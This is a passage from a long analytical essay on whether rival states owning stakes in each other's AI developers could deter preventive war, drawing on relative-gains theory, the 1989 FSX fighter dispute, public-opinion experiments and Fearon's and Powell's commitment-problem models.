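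The table shows an example calculated from the model's equations. The probability of conflict is 50%, each country's share of the pool equals its share of total arms, and both countries value the future as much as the present. The income gains from trade are invented.

| | Large, no trade | Small, no trade | Large, with trade | Small, with trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 100 | 20 | 101 | 30 |
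| Consumption | 47.6 | 10.5 | 48.2 | 15.8 |
| Savings | 44.8 | 5.9 | 44.0 | 9.2 |
| Arms | 7.6 | 3.6 | 8.8 | 5.0 |
| Share of the pool in a conflict | 68% | 32% | 64% | 36% |

Without trade, the large country has five times the income of the small one but only about twice the arms. Trade raises the large country's income by 1, but it then spends 1.2 more on arms because its rival has become stronger. It consumes slightly more in the first period but less in the second, whether or not there is a conflict. Overall it is a little worse off, so it refuses to trade, even though it cares only about its own consumption.

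Two countries of equal size gain equally from trade, which leaves the balance of power unchanged. Garfinkel and colleagues found that even when conflict may follow, trade remains the best policy for both countries unless they differ enough in size. In their numerical results, a higher probability of conflict tends to widen the range of sizes at which the larger country refuses to trade. The prospect of trade in the second period instead makes trade in the first more attractive.

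They illustrate these trade-offs with three historical rivalries, without claiming that the cases prove the model. Britain was already preparing for a possible war in 1912 but kept trading with Germany until the First World War began. Germany was Britain's second-largest export market, and British shipbuilders used German metal. The United States, by contrast, supplied 66% of Japan's imported petroleum in the late 1930s and expected to lose little by cutting it off. It moved towards a total embargo after Japan invaded French Indochina in 1940. The United States had also designed export controls against the Soviet bloc by 1949, but its allies began to relax their own sanctions in 1954, once the fear of open war had passed.

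Under this model, the country that pays the dividends may have reason to block cross-ownership. If B leads in AI and A receives a fifth of the profits, A can spend that money on weapons or on its own AI project. B might then have to spend more on defence than it gains from the arrangement. B has more reason to block A's stake the further ahead it is and the more likely it thinks a conflict is. The United States and China are much closer in economic size than the countries in the table, which favours a deal, but a large lead in AI could change that.

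The model cannot show whether a stake would prevent a conflict, because Garfinkel and colleagues deliberately fixed the probability of conflict, q, so that neither country can change it. Supporters of cross-ownership hope to lower that probability. If dividends made A less likely to attack, B might save more on arms than it lost from A's new income.

### Why pure rivalry cannot make both sides worse off

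All these models assume that rivals share some interests. James Fearon's *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (2018) points out that if states' interests were purely opposed, anarchy could not make both of them worse off, because every loss for one would be an equal gain for the other. Realists who describe arms races and wars as a tragedy for everyone involved must therefore think that states care about something besides the gap between them.

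If governments A and B cared only about the gap between them, neither would regret an exchange in which each destroyed $500 billion worth of the other's data centres, because the gap would stay the same. Almost nobody would expect real governments to react that way. Anyone who warns that an AI race could end in disaster for both sides already accepts that they share an interest in avoiding it, and a financial stake in the rival is one way to increase that interest.

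A and B still have opposing interests when they divide the profits. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point*, following the political scientist R. Harrison Wagner, argues that states always divide a disputed good at each other's expense. Its example is the 1993 border agreement between China and India, which confirmed the existing line. Both countries may have benefited from the resulting goodwill, but India still had less territory than it wanted. Likewise, A and B can both want B's developer to succeed while disagreeing about every percentage point of A's stake.

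Fearon's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) models cooperation as a bargain over which agreement to make, followed by the problem of enforcing it. If states expect to deal with each other for a long time, enforcement becomes easier because a cheater has more future cooperation to lose, but bargaining becomes harder because the terms will last longer, so each side has more reason to hold out for better ones. With a k of 1, the stakes that suit both A and B run from 33% to 67%. For a $2 trillion developer, that range spans about $670 billion, which gives each government a good reason to keep arguing while the race continues.

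## 1991–2017: studies of how governments and publics weighed a rival's gains

The models describe when a government would have reason to give up profit to hold back a rival, but not how often governments do so. Grieco's work on the Tokyo Round had produced only two informative cases. In *Do Relative Gains Matter?* (1991), the political scientist Michael Mastanduno looked for more cases in American policy towards Japan, a military ally whose manufacturers were catching up with or overtaking American ones in several industries. One of his cases was a dispute over a fighter aircraft. *Relative Gains in the Shadow of a Trade War* (Yeung and Quek, 2022) quotes his finding of "clear signs of relative gains-seeking behavior" in US policymaking in the late 1980s.

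### The FSX fighter

In the 1980s Japan planned to replace its F-1 fighter with a new aircraft, the FSX. Its military research institute announced in 1985 that Japanese industry could develop everything except the engine for about $1 billion. The US Department of Defense wanted Japan to buy American fighters but thought this very unlikely, so in 1986 it suggested developing the aircraft together. *U.S.-Japan Codevelopment* (1990), a review by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reports that Japan agreed in 1987 to base the FSX on the F-16, an American fighter from General Dynamics. The two governments signed a memorandum in November 1988.

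| | United States | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Development costs | None | All of an estimated $1.2 billion |
| Development work | 40%, worth about $480 million | 60%, worth about $720 million |
| Technology | Free access to whatever Japan derived from the F-16, and an option to buy Japan's own inventions | F-16 design data, and help in making the aircraft's systems work together |

Judged by contracts alone, this was a good deal for the United States, and Japan was paying for everything. Japanese firms would get $240 million more work than American ones, so Grieco's formula puts the value to the United States at 480 − 240k million dollars, which is positive as long as k is less than 2.

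Critics worried more about what Japanese engineers would learn. Earlier F-16 agreements had given allies the information they needed to build and maintain the aircraft, but the FSX also required design data, such as wind-tunnel test results. In *U.S.-Japan FS-X Codevelopment Program*, Conahan (1989), a senior GAO official, told a House committee that Japan would gain valuable experience in combining complex systems, a skill that some experts thought it lacked. No single joint project would close the gap with American aerospace companies, but together such projects would save Japanese firms time and money in catching up.

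The technology the United States would get in return looked less valuable. Japan planned to make much of the wing from composite materials bonded together in an oven, which it hoped would make the wing 25% lighter than a metal one. The US Air Force had tested this approach in the 1970s and rejected it for combat wings. GAO judged that American industry was ahead in both composites and radar, although Conahan cautioned that the United States knew too little about the Japanese versions to make a firm comparison.

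The Department of Defense had deliberately kept trade out of the negotiations. A law of September 1988 required it to consult the Department of Commerce about how such agreements would affect American industry. But Defense gave Commerce only a cursory briefing in October and refused in November to hand over the memorandum. Commerce and members of Congress then questioned whether the terms were fair. In February 1989 President George H. W. Bush ordered a review, which the two departments led jointly.

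Supporters of the deal argued that Japan would build the fighter alone if the United States pushed too hard. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Japan Agree on FSX Jet Fighter* reports that Mel Levine, a congressman from California, thought this "would be less harmful" than joint production. Levine argued that joint production would give Japan a foothold in commercial aircraft, one of the few markets that Americans still dominated. He was therefore willing to give up $480 million of development work, and more in production, to deny Japan that help.

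The revised terms gave American companies more of the work and limited what Japan could learn. Japan had at first refused to let General Dynamics build any of the composite wings, but gave in when the Americans were ready to abandon the project over it. In April 1989 it also promised American firms about 40% of any production work. The Commerce and Defense departments drew up a list of F-16 data to withhold, on both military and commercial grounds, and the United States kept the source code for the flight-control computer.

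Congress still nearly overruled the administration. On 16 May the Senate rejected an outright ban but approved an amendment that Bush opposed. Voteview's *101st Congress > House > Vote 73* (1989) records that on 7 June the House voted 241 to 168 for the resolution, which urged the President to keep critical engine technologies from Japan in any production agreement. The summary in Voteview's *101st Congress > Senate > Vote 67* also includes a clause blocking the deal if the President found that the likely damage to American industry's competitive position outweighed the benefits. This clause is closer to Grieco's formula than to his verbal rule, because a large enough benefit could make up for Japan's advantage.

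Bush vetoed the resolution on 31 July, arguing in *Message to the Senate Returning Without Approval the Bill* (1989) that it was unnecessary and infringed on presidential powers. In September senators voted 66 to 34 to override the veto, one vote short of the two-thirds needed, according to Voteview's *101st Congress > Senate > Vote 175* (1989).

The project went ahead on the revised terms, and the critics turned out to be right about how much Japan would learn. In *Troubled Partnership*, a history of the project, Lorell (1996) recounts how a plan to minimally modify the F-16 led to a world-class aircraft that Japanese industry largely developed. But in *Conflicting U.S. Objectives in Weapon System Codevelopment* (1995), Lorell thought that Japan would in all likelihood have developed its own fighter without the United States. A U.S. refusal to cooperate might still have slowed Japan down.

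Neorealists trace worry about a partner's gains to a state's fear for its survival, but in the FSX dispute the Defense Department was less worried than the Commerce Department. In a statement published by the American Presidency Project, the administration listed Japan's growing ability to share the burden of defending the Pacific as a benefit. Opponents had commercial reasons for their view, since a company that trains a competitor can lose future sales, which is an absolute loss as well as a relative one. Legro and Moravcsik (1999) complained that most realists tested their explanations only against other versions of realism, and not against theories about domestic interests. Realism and theories about domestic interests could each explain the FSX votes.

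The revised terms bear more directly on cross-ownership. They compensated American firms with a larger share of the work, much as a larger stake in B's AI developer would compensate A. But American officials also restricted Japan's access to technology, which they would have had no reason to do if they had cared only about how the two countries divided the income. A's shares would not impose a similar restriction on B.

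### Satellites and high-definition television

Mastanduno compared the fighter with satellites and high-definition television, two other technologies in which Americans feared that Japanese government support would help Japanese companies take the lead. The United States threatened trade sanctions over satellites in 1989 because Japanese government agencies favoured Japanese suppliers, and in 1990 Japan agreed to let foreign companies compete for many of the agencies' satellite contracts. The United States did much less about television. American electronics firms asked for federal money to develop the technology, but the Bush administration largely refused.

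The size of Japan's likely gain doesn't easily explain the difference, because supporters of high-definition television expected it to create a huge market for chips and displays. The action each case required of the government may explain more. Demanding that Japan buy foreign satellites cost taxpayers nothing and suited an administration that believed in open markets. Bargaining for more FSX work also cost little. Subsidising television research would have meant paying for an industrial policy that senior officials opposed on principle.

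If so, concern about a rival's gains is most likely to change policy when acting on it requires little sacrifice and fits what officials already believe. A government worried about a rival's AI has options less dangerous than sabotage, such as refusing to sell the rival advanced chips, and may well try them first. A stake in the rival's developer would discourage those measures too, because anything that slows the developer reduces the value of the shares.

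### Trading with a likely enemy

Japan was an ally in 1989, and few Americans expected to fight it. *Trading with the Enemy* (Liberman 1996) examines Britain's trade with Germany before the First World War and American trade with Japan before the Second, when war was a real prospect. If governments give up income to keep a rival from gaining, one would expect them to do so when the rival may soon use its gains against them.

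Liberman concluded that relative economic gains had not mattered much in either case. Even the American move towards an embargo on Japan came roughly three years after Japan launched its full-scale invasion of China.

Liberman thought this was likely whenever there were several great powers. Alliances can shift, so giving up trade with one of the others may not make a state safer. The countries that threaten each other most are also unlikely to gain very unequally from trade, and economic conflict can make an enemy more dangerous. Liberman therefore expected that fear of a rival's gains would not hinder economic cooperation after the Cold War.

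Bonfatti and O'Rourke (2014) built a model in which a country that is catching up, but depends on imported strategic materials, may attack first because its rivals could blockade it. The model was partly meant to explain why Japan attacked the West in 1941 rather than the reverse.

Liberman also argued that earlier studies had exaggerated the importance of relative gains because they failed to separate policies meant to make a country safer from policies meant to make it richer. The FSX dispute presents the same problem, because an American official who wanted to protect Boeing's sales could have supported the same restrictions as one who feared a stronger Japan.

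Some trade even continues during wars. *Sleeping with the Enemy*, a statistical study of seven pairs of states since 1870, found that war had no significant effect on trade between them in most cases. The book *Trade in War* explains why governments might allow this. A government considers how quickly the enemy could turn a product into military strength and how much long-term income it would lose by stopping sales. It has reason to ban a product only if the enemy can use it soon and the lost income would be small. Otherwise it may allow sales to continue, either because the enemy would benefit too late to affect the war or because its own future security depends on the revenue.

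The same reasoning suggests that A might put up with B's profits from AI if B needed ten years to turn them into weapons. If B's AI could design weapons or find weaknesses in A's computer networks within weeks, A's restraint would depend on the income it would lose, which would be greater if A held a large stake.

These studies make it plausible that governments would keep a stake in a rival through years of suspicion, because governments have kept up other profitable ties with likely enemies. They give less reason to think the stake would prevent war. Britain and Germany traded heavily until 1914 and still went to war. Liberman asked whether fear of war stopped trade, but the case for cross-ownership depends on whether income from the stake would deter an attack.

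Trade also pays sooner than shares do. A British exporter received payment for each shipment and could stop sending more if relations worsened. Most of the value of a stake in an AI developer lies in future profits, and B could freeze A's shares during a crisis. If A expected this, the shares would no longer deter it from attacking. Liberman's argument about shifting alliances would also be weaker if only the United States and China could lead in AI.

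### Experiments with individual Americans

Any two historical disputes differ in more than how much the rival gains. A survey experiment can vary the rival's gain alone, but its respondents are usually ordinary citizens rather than officials.

Yeung and Quek describe an experiment that David Rousseau published in 2002. Undergraduates at four American universities, and a separate sample of Virginia residents, considered a trade agreement with small economic gains for the United States and major ones for its partner. Rousseau randomly varied whether the partner was Russia, China, Japan or Canada. People were more likely to support the agreement with Russia or Canada than with China or Japan. Fear of military power can't easily explain this, since Russia had thousands of nuclear weapons and Japan was an ally with none. But the partner gained more in every version, so the experiment measured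 the effect of the partner's identity, not the effect of unequal gains.

Herrmann, Tetlock and Diascro (2001) varied both the trading partner and how the gains were divided. A sizable share of their American respondents favoured trade restrictions most strongly when the United States gained less than a partner that was both wealthy and an enemy.

Mutz and Kim (2017), in *The Impact of In-group Favoritism on Trade Preferences*, tested whether people would prefer a trade policy that hurt the partner country even if it brought the United States no extra gain. In December 2013 they surveyed 2,350 Americans from a panel designed to represent the country. Some read about a policy that would create jobs in both countries, and others about one that would create jobs in the United States but destroy them in the partner country.

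If the American gain is the same under both policies, but the partner gains h jobs under one and loses h under the other, Grieco's formula makes the second worth 2kh more. Anyone with a k above zero should therefore prefer it. On average, the respondents showed no such preference. Mean support on a four-point scale was 2.78 for one policy and 2.74 for the other, a difference that chance could easily explain.

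Two groups did care about the partner's gains. People who scored above the median for "social dominance orientation", a measure of how much someone values hierarchy over equality, preferred the policy that hurt the partner, while people below the median preferred the one that helped both countries. The second group, about half of the sample, had indicated in an earlier survey that trade helps jobs in one country at the other's expense. The policy that hurt the partner appealed more to them than to other respondents. In a statistical model that included both traits, holding this view of trade reduced the odds of stronger support for the policy that helped both countries by about 44%.

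The same divisions could exist among officials. If so, a government's sensitivity to a rival's gains might change after an election, even if the balance of power stayed the same. An official who sees AI as a contest with only one winner might also be harder to persuade with dividends.

Yeung and Quek saw a problem with the design. A policy that destroys foreign jobs improves America's relative position but also harms people, so sympathy might have cancelled out a preference for staying ahead. In August 2018, during the trade war between the United States and China, they ran an experiment that separated these two motives. They recruited 1,733 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks.

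Half of the respondents considered removing limits on imports, which would benefit both countries. The rest considered imposing limits, which would benefit Americans and hurt the partner. Within each half, some also learned that the partner's gain or loss would be significantly greater than the American gain. The table gives average support on a scale from 0 to 6.

| Policy and partner | Without the extra information | With the extra information | Change |
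|---|---|---|---|
| Remove limits, China | 4.40 | 3.69 | −0.71 |
| Remove limits, unnamed country | 4.89 | 4.59 | −0.29 |
| Impose limits, China | 3.39 | 2.82 | −0.57 |
| Impose limits, unnamed country | 3.38 | 2.58 | −0.80 |

When both countries stood to gain, support fell if China would gain more, with the share of people in favour dropping by about 11 percentage points. Support fell less when the other country was unnamed, and that drop could have been due to chance. Even when China would gain more, average support stayed above the scale's midpoint of 3, so a profitable deal kept most of its appeal.

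Import limits improve America's relative position most when they do the most damage abroad, but that damage reduced public support for the limits, even when the people harmed were Chinese. Sabotage also harms the other side, so public reluctance to cause harm might strengthen the deterrent effect of a financial stake in a rival. This would only help if the public had a say, which is unlikely when a government is planning a secret cyberattack.

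None of these experiments estimates k. To do so, a researcher would have to offer people a choice between a larger gain for their own country and a smaller gap with the rival, and vary the amounts until they switched. Mutz and Kim kept the American gain the same in the two policies they compared, and Yeung and Quek did not put numbers on the gains. The respondents were also thinking about jobs and welfare, not about a rival that might use its gains to dominate them.

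Surveys about AI are closer to the subject but don't measure this trade-off either. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* reports an experiment in which Americans read different messages about an AI arms race with China. Most hardly changed their views, although one led to a 27% drop in agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 43% of Americans considered it extremely or very important for their country to lead the world in developing AI.

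Voters may still value other things more than a lead over China. In a poll of 2,702 registered voters, a majority preferred stricter regulation of AI even if the United States might lose its lead to China (Swartz, 2026, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*). They were weighing the lead against safety, however, and might answer differently if the alternative were dividends from a Chinese company.

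### If the contest might end

None of these cases involved a technology that people expected to end the contest between the two sides. If the FSX agreement had proved too generous to Japan, the United States could have withheld technology from the next joint project. It would also have had time to notice the problem because, according to GAO, Japan's share of the aerospace market was still small compared with the American and European shares. Britain and the United States feared wars with Germany and Japan, but they did not expect a few more years of trade to leave them permanently defenceless.

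A government can be relaxed about a rival's gains when it has time to respond to them. The low sensitivity Liberman found may therefore be a poor guide to how a government would react if its rival were close to a decisive strategic advantage. If an American congressman like Levine would turn down hundreds of millions of dollars in work to keep an ally from learning to build airliners, others might turn down far more to keep an adversary from building AGI first.

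The governments in these cases were also deciding whether to share technology or keep trading, not whether to destroy something they partly owned. Levine wanted to keep the F-16's designs from Japan, but nobody in Washington proposed to sabotage the fighter Japan might then build on its own.

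## 1995–2006: why a promised payment may not settle a shift in power

Most answers to the relative-gains objection so far have involved compensation. Grieco's formula gives the size of the stake that would make up for a rival's lead, and Washington went ahead with the FSX after American firms got more of the work. But compensation only helps if it arrives, and a stake in an AI developer would pay most of its dividends after the developer had succeeded. By then, the developer's government might be strong enough to block the payments.

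This objection is harder to answer than Grieco's because it assumes less about what states want. Even if A cares only about its own income, not B's, and trusts B's present leaders, it has a reason to attack B's project today if it expects that B will later be able to stop paying and that nobody could make it continue. Powell's 1991 model already contained this problem, and work published between 1995 and 2006 set out when it leads to war.

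### Why rational states fight

James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) treats war as a puzzle because war is costly, so there should be some agreement that both sides prefer to fighting. Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 100, A would win a war 70% of the time, and the war would cost each side 10. A expects 60 from fighting and B expects 20. Any peaceful division that gives A between 60 and 80 leaves both at least as well off as fighting would.

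Fearon found two main reasons why rational governments might fight anyway. One is that each government has private knowledge of its own strength or resolve, and an incentive to mislead the other about it. In 1904 Russian leaders thought they could almost certainly beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty. Japan could hardly correct the Russians by explaining how it planned to win, because that would have made winning less likely.

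AI could lead to similar misjudgements. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay that applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence, points out that satellite images show a data centre's capacity but not the algorithms it runs. A shareholder might learn a little more from the company's accounts, though revenue is a poor guide to what an unreleased system can do.

The other reason is the commitment problem. Two governments can agree fully about their relative strength and still not trust each other to keep a bargain. Fearon compared them to two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back but would rather live in peace than face a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can convincingly promise to leave the other alone.

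States face the same difficulty if attacking first greatly improves their chances. Suppose whichever side strikes first wins 70% of the time, and war again costs each side 10. A and B will each keep the peace only if they get at least 60, but there is only 100 to divide. Exchanging shares wouldn't help, because it only redivides the 100. Fearon doubted that first-strike advantages had often been this large, since even in July 1914 European leaders did not reason this way.

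Fearon thought preventive war, in which a state fights now because it expects to be weaker later, was more common. The declining state fears "the peace it will have to accept" once its rival has grown stronger, even if it doesn't expect the rival to attack. Fearon's example is the war over Kuwait, which the United States fought to stop Iraq from controlling enough oil to dictate terms, not because it expected an Iraqi invasion. A might likewise sabotage B's AI without ever expecting B to send an army.

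Germany's position in 1914 shows why promises may not help. German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power, which would let Russia push harder against Austria in the Balkans. Russia could have promised restraint, but once it was strong enough to get its way, it would have been tempted to try. Fearon thought such a deal so obviously unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. Germany's fear made its leaders more willing to risk war, though it did not cause the war by itself, since Berlin seems to have hoped at first that Russia would back down.

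### A two-period illustration

The following numbers are invented. In each of two periods, A and B can divide a prize of 1, which stands for all the income available to them. A is stronger today, but B's AI will make B stronger by the second period.

If A goes to war now, it has a 0.7 chance of winning the prize in both periods, and fighting reduces its payoff by 0.1. War is therefore worth 0.7 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.3 to A.

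If A keeps the peace, the most B can give it today is all of the first prize, worth 1. By the second period, A's chance of winning a war will have fallen to 0.05. Fighting would then be worth 0.05 − 0.1 = −0.05 to A, so A could not credibly threaten war and B could keep the whole second prize. A therefore attacks, because war is worth 1.3 to it and peace is worth at most 1.

Both could have done better without a war. If war also costs B 0.1, B expects only 0.3 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.5 from fighting. If B instead gave A the first prize and 40% of the second, A would get 1.4 and B would get 0.6, so B would gladly agree. But when the second period came, B would gain by keeping the whole second prize, and A can foresee this. B can't solve the problem by giving A more in the first period, because it is already giving A the whole first prize.

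Now suppose B promises A a stake x in the second prize, and A thinks B will honour the promise with probability q. Peace is then worth 1 + qx to A, so A keeps the peace only if qx is at least 0.3.

| Stake B promises | How likely B must be to pay |
|---|---|
| 20% | Even certainty is not enough |
| 30% | 100% |
| 35% | 86% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 75% | 40% |

With these numbers, Bostrom's suggested ceiling of 20% would fail even if A trusted B completely. A larger stake can make up for some distrust, but it also gives B more to gain by cancelling it. Raising the stake x from 35% to 75% could therefore lower q.

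The example makes two assumptions that favour the stake. The first is that A gets the whole of the first prize. If A got only half, it would need another 0.8 later, so even an 80% stake would be enough only if payment were certain. The second is that A loses only the money if B breaks its promise. If B would also do A damage worth 1, B would have to be 96% likely to honour a 35% stake, instead of 86%.

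These calculations do not depend on k, the weight that Grieco thought states put on a rival's lead. A attacks because it expects to be poorer if it waits.

### When power shifts too fast for compensation

Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) gave a general condition for this kind of failure. Two sides divide an income in every period but cannot bind themselves to future divisions. Either can use force to secure a share, although force destroys part of the income. The share each could secure changes over time. Bargaining fails if, from one period to the next, one side's position improves by more than the two sides together save by not fighting.

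In the illustration, B could secure 0.5 by fighting today and 0.95 − 0.1 = 0.85 by fighting in the second period, a gain of 0.35. War today would leave the two sides with 1.3 + 0.5 = 1.8 out of a possible 2, so peace saves 0.2. A attacks because B's gain from waiting is larger than the amount peace saves.

Skilful bargaining would not make the deal work. B will never accept less than 0.85 in the second period, because it could get that much by fighting. A can therefore count on at most 0.15 in that period, so peace is worth at most 1.15 to A, still less than 1.3.

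The result would change if A's chance of winning fell only from 0.7 to 0.4. Fighting in the second period would then be worth 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to A. B would have to pay at least that much to avoid a war, and 0.3 is exactly what A needs, so A would get its money without having to trust B. If A's chance fell below 0.2, B would later be unwilling to make any payment large enough to keep the peace.

Powell also derived a threshold for states that value the distant future almost as much as the present. If war destroys a fraction d of what the two sides could divide, war becomes certain once A expects its chance of winning to fall by more than d/(1 − d).

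| Share of the income that war destroys | Expected fall in A's chance of winning that makes war certain |
|---|---|
| 10% | More than 11 percentage points |
| 20% | More than 25 points |
| One third | More than 50 points |
| Half or more | No fall is large enough |

A nuclear war presumably belongs in the last row. A covert cyberattack might destroy far less than 10%, in which case even a modest expected shift would make A attack.

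The condition assumes that attacking would settle the matter. In *The Armed Peace*, Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) criticised the standard explanation for not specifying how fighting removes the commitment problem. This criticism is particularly relevant to sabotage, because B can rebuild a wrecked data centre and resume its project. Suppose that A's victory has only an even chance of lasting into the second period. Attacking is then worth 0.7 × 1.5 − 0.1 = 0.95, which is less than the 1 that A gets from peace, so A would leave B alone even without a stake. A stake matters less when the damage A can do is less lasting.

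Powell described two further causes of war, and a stake would do little to prevent either. One is the cost of deterrence. President Eisenhower wrote in 1953 that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might "drive us to war". In a simple version of Powell's model, at least one side prefers war if fighting would destroy less than the two sides spend on deterring each other, for example if war would destroy 10% of their resources and they spend 15% on deterrence every year. An expensive, open-ended AI race could create the same temptation. Dividends would move money from one side to the other without reducing the total they spend on the race.

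The other reason a payment may fail is domestic politics. A ruling faction may choose war if victory would help it stay in power, even though the country as a whole would be worse off. Dividends for A's citizens might therefore fail to restrain leaders who expected to lose office if B won the race.

### Why the winner might stop paying

The value of q depends on what would happen to B if it broke its promise. In the illustration, A can do nothing because its threat to fight has become worthless, but other countries might punish B. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* says the usual penalty for breaking a treaty is ostracism, with worse prospects for trade and military cooperation. It also notes that a country with a decisive strategic advantage could, by definition, ignore such a penalty. It estimates a more than 50% chance that a country would gain such an advantage if it alone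 developed superintelligence.

B could try to reassure A by arranging to lose something if it broke its word. The main difficulty, which Patell and Guest call the power shift problem, is that the penalty must still matter to B after it becomes more powerful. A $400 billion deposit held abroad, for example, would restrain B much less if AI had made its economy ten times larger.

Rapid growth would also make some promises easier to keep. If B owed A a fixed $400 billion, it might pay because the money no longer mattered much. A 35% stake would not become easier to honor, because the payment would grow with the profits.

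B's intentions may also change, as Waltz had warned. Patell and Guest add that leaders may become more aggressive as domination becomes achievable, and they doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, particularly if the country seemed to benefit. B's other investors might object if it seized shares, but a government can freeze an adversary's holdings without freezing anyone else's.

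Several writers have looked for commitments that B could not later undo. Patell and Guest use the term "foreclosure guarantees" for actions that would make it difficult or impossible for a country to threaten another's survival. The essay on AI and war suggests developing better lie detection, to show whether leaders mean to keep the treaties they sign, and AI that refuses to help its host country disempower others. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, mention that AGI itself might enable countries to make binding commitments.

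A guarantee of this kind would have to be in place, and A would have to believe in it, before A lost the ability to respond. It would protect A's dividends and also limit the harm B could do. The essay argues that a guaranteed share of the abundance created by superintelligence would be very attractive compared with risking a nuclear war. In the illustration, any stake above 30% would be enough if A could be certain of receiving it.

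*The Manhattan Trap* is more pessimistic, arguing that no realistic commitment between states can change their payoffs when survival is at stake. That is plausible if A is sure that B's success would let B decide whether A survives. If A is unsure, a modest change in its expectations could prevent an attack.

### Gradual progress and a sudden lead

Since the size of each shift matters so much, a slow change in power might be easier to manage than a sudden one. Fearon (1996) studied a version of this question in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*. In the model, two states, A and B, divide territory each year, and the territory each holds determines its chance of winning a war the following year. B proposes a division, and A either accepts it or fights.

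Fearon found that the states never fight, even though B will use any concession to demand more. This holds if the states don't enjoy gambling, if they can divide the territory as finely as they like, and if the odds of winning change continuously with the territory each side holds. B can then always find a demand so small that A would rather accept it than go to war, and B makes another small demand the next year.

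Suppose states A and B divide a territory, and each state's chance of winning a war equals its share. War would cost A a year's income from the whole territory, and A values next year's income at 90% of this year's. Under Fearon's equations, B then takes 1% of the territory each year. If they start with half each, A has nothing left after about 50 years. If territory had no effect on power, B would take 10% at once and then stop. A's fear of future demands makes it resist more firmly, but it still loses all its territory.

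Whether the concessions stop depends on how strongly territory affects the chance of winning. If each additional percentage point of territory raised that chance by only half a point, the process would settle with B holding 70%. If each raised it by more than a point, whichever state started with a clear advantage could gradually eliminate its rival, or come close to it. B may therefore come to dominate A even if they bargain peacefully.

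War becomes possible when a small concession would sharply increase the recipient's chance of winning. Fearon gives the example of two states separated by a river. Each can defend its own bank but would quickly lose everything if the other got across. Suppose B has become strong enough to expect more from war than the half it holds. A small strip of land on A's side might satisfy B for the moment, and B would like to promise to stop there. But once across the river, B would have every reason to take the rest, so A fights instead of giving up the strip.

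In Fearon's model, a jump in power of any size can cause war if the states are patient enough. Powell showed that this result depends on treating war as a one-time cost, which becomes insignificant beside an endless stream of future income. If war permanently destroys a share d of that income, only a jump of at least d/(1 − d) makes war certain. For example, if war destroys a fifth of the income, the jump must be at least 25 percentage points. Ordinary rivers and mountain ranges therefore probably matter less than Fearon's result suggested.

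Unlike a transfer of territory, AI progress can increase B's power without any concession from A. Powell's condition still applies because it depends on how fast power shifts, not on the cause. If B's lead grows by a few percentage points a year, each year's dividend has to compensate A only for a small loss of power, and A can still retaliate if B stops paying. If B gains a large lead suddenly, A's loss is too large for one year's dividend to cover, and A can no longer retaliate. A therefore has to decide before the lead appears whether to attack, when its shares may be paying well but the largest dividends are still only promises.

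Rendall and colleagues contrast a slow arrival of superintelligence, which would give states time to adapt, with an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors and one state might quickly gain a decisive advantage. Governments will not know in advance which to expect. Rendall and colleagues add that fears of a first strike could lead states to act quickly in a crisis, even if the fears were unjustified.

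A doubtful promise can also be more useful when the shift in power is uncertain. In the two-period illustration, suppose A is unsure whether B will gain its sudden lead. If B doesn't, A's chance of winning stays at 0.7 and it can hold out for 0.6 in the second period. Even without a stake, A keeps the peace if it puts the chance of a sudden lead at 50% or less. With a 35% stake that B is only half likely to honour after gaining the lead, that limit rises to about 71%. The same promise would fail if A were certain of B's lead, because it would be worth only 0.175 on average and A would need 0.3.

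Patell and Guest reach a similar conclusion about reassurance in general. An adversary may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, that it would last, or that the United States would use it to threaten other countries' survival. The more of these doubts an adversary has, the less the United States has to do to keep it from attacking.

### Dividing the profits and keeping the balance

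In the conclusion of *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, Fearon distinguished the relative-gains problem from a bargaining problem, such as a dispute over whether A's stake should be 35% or 40%.

Relative gains block a deal only if the side that gains more cannot commit not to use its advantage to extract further concessions, and the two sides cannot divide the gains in a way that preserves their relative bargaining power. Fearon therefore treated relative gains as a commitment problem, which the threat of retaliation may not solve because today's deal can leave the side that gained less too weak to retaliate.

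Fearon complained that supporters of the relative-gains argument had not explained why states could not divide the gains suitably. Grieco had answered in 1993 that states sometimes do receive unequal gains, and that it was implausible to expect them to routinely bargain the difference away. Fearon thought that if disagreement over the terms prevented a balanced division, the relative-gains problem might arise only when states also had a bargaining problem.

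For AI, the explanation may be simpler. B can divide its developer's profits in any proportion, but sharing them does not divide the military power that the AI provides.

B could instead share some of the power, which later writers on AI distinguish from sharing only the benefits. Fearon's 1995 article points out that a rising state can have an incentive to give away or limit some of its new strength, because this may prevent an attack. In earlier centuries, European states that gained territory were expected to let others make compensating gains, a custom Fearon interprets as a way to reduce the incentive for preventive war.

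In the illustration, suppose B transfers enough capability to A to keep A's later chance of winning at 0.4 instead of 0.05. A can then enforce a payment of 0.3 in the second period. B keeps 0.7, more than the 0.5 it would expect from war, so the transfer can be worthwhile even if B cares only about itself.

A might use its new capability to demand more. Finland faced this risk in 1939, when the Soviet Union wanted some tiny islands that Stalin apparently considered necessary for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they feared Stalin would use the islands to press them for further concessions. Fearon suggests that Stalin's inability to make a believable promise may have contributed to the Winter War, which both sides clearly wanted to avoid.

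## 2013–2026: what sharing the prize changes in models of an AI race

Fearon and Powell took a shift in power as given and asked whether two states could bargain over it. In an AI race, the shift depends partly on how hard each side pushes, and pushing harder can make a disaster more likely for both. Researchers have modeled this choice since 2013. Several of the models let the winner share the prize, though none gives competitors shares in each other. In most of them, the effect of such a stake is easy to work out.

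### Enmity and safety

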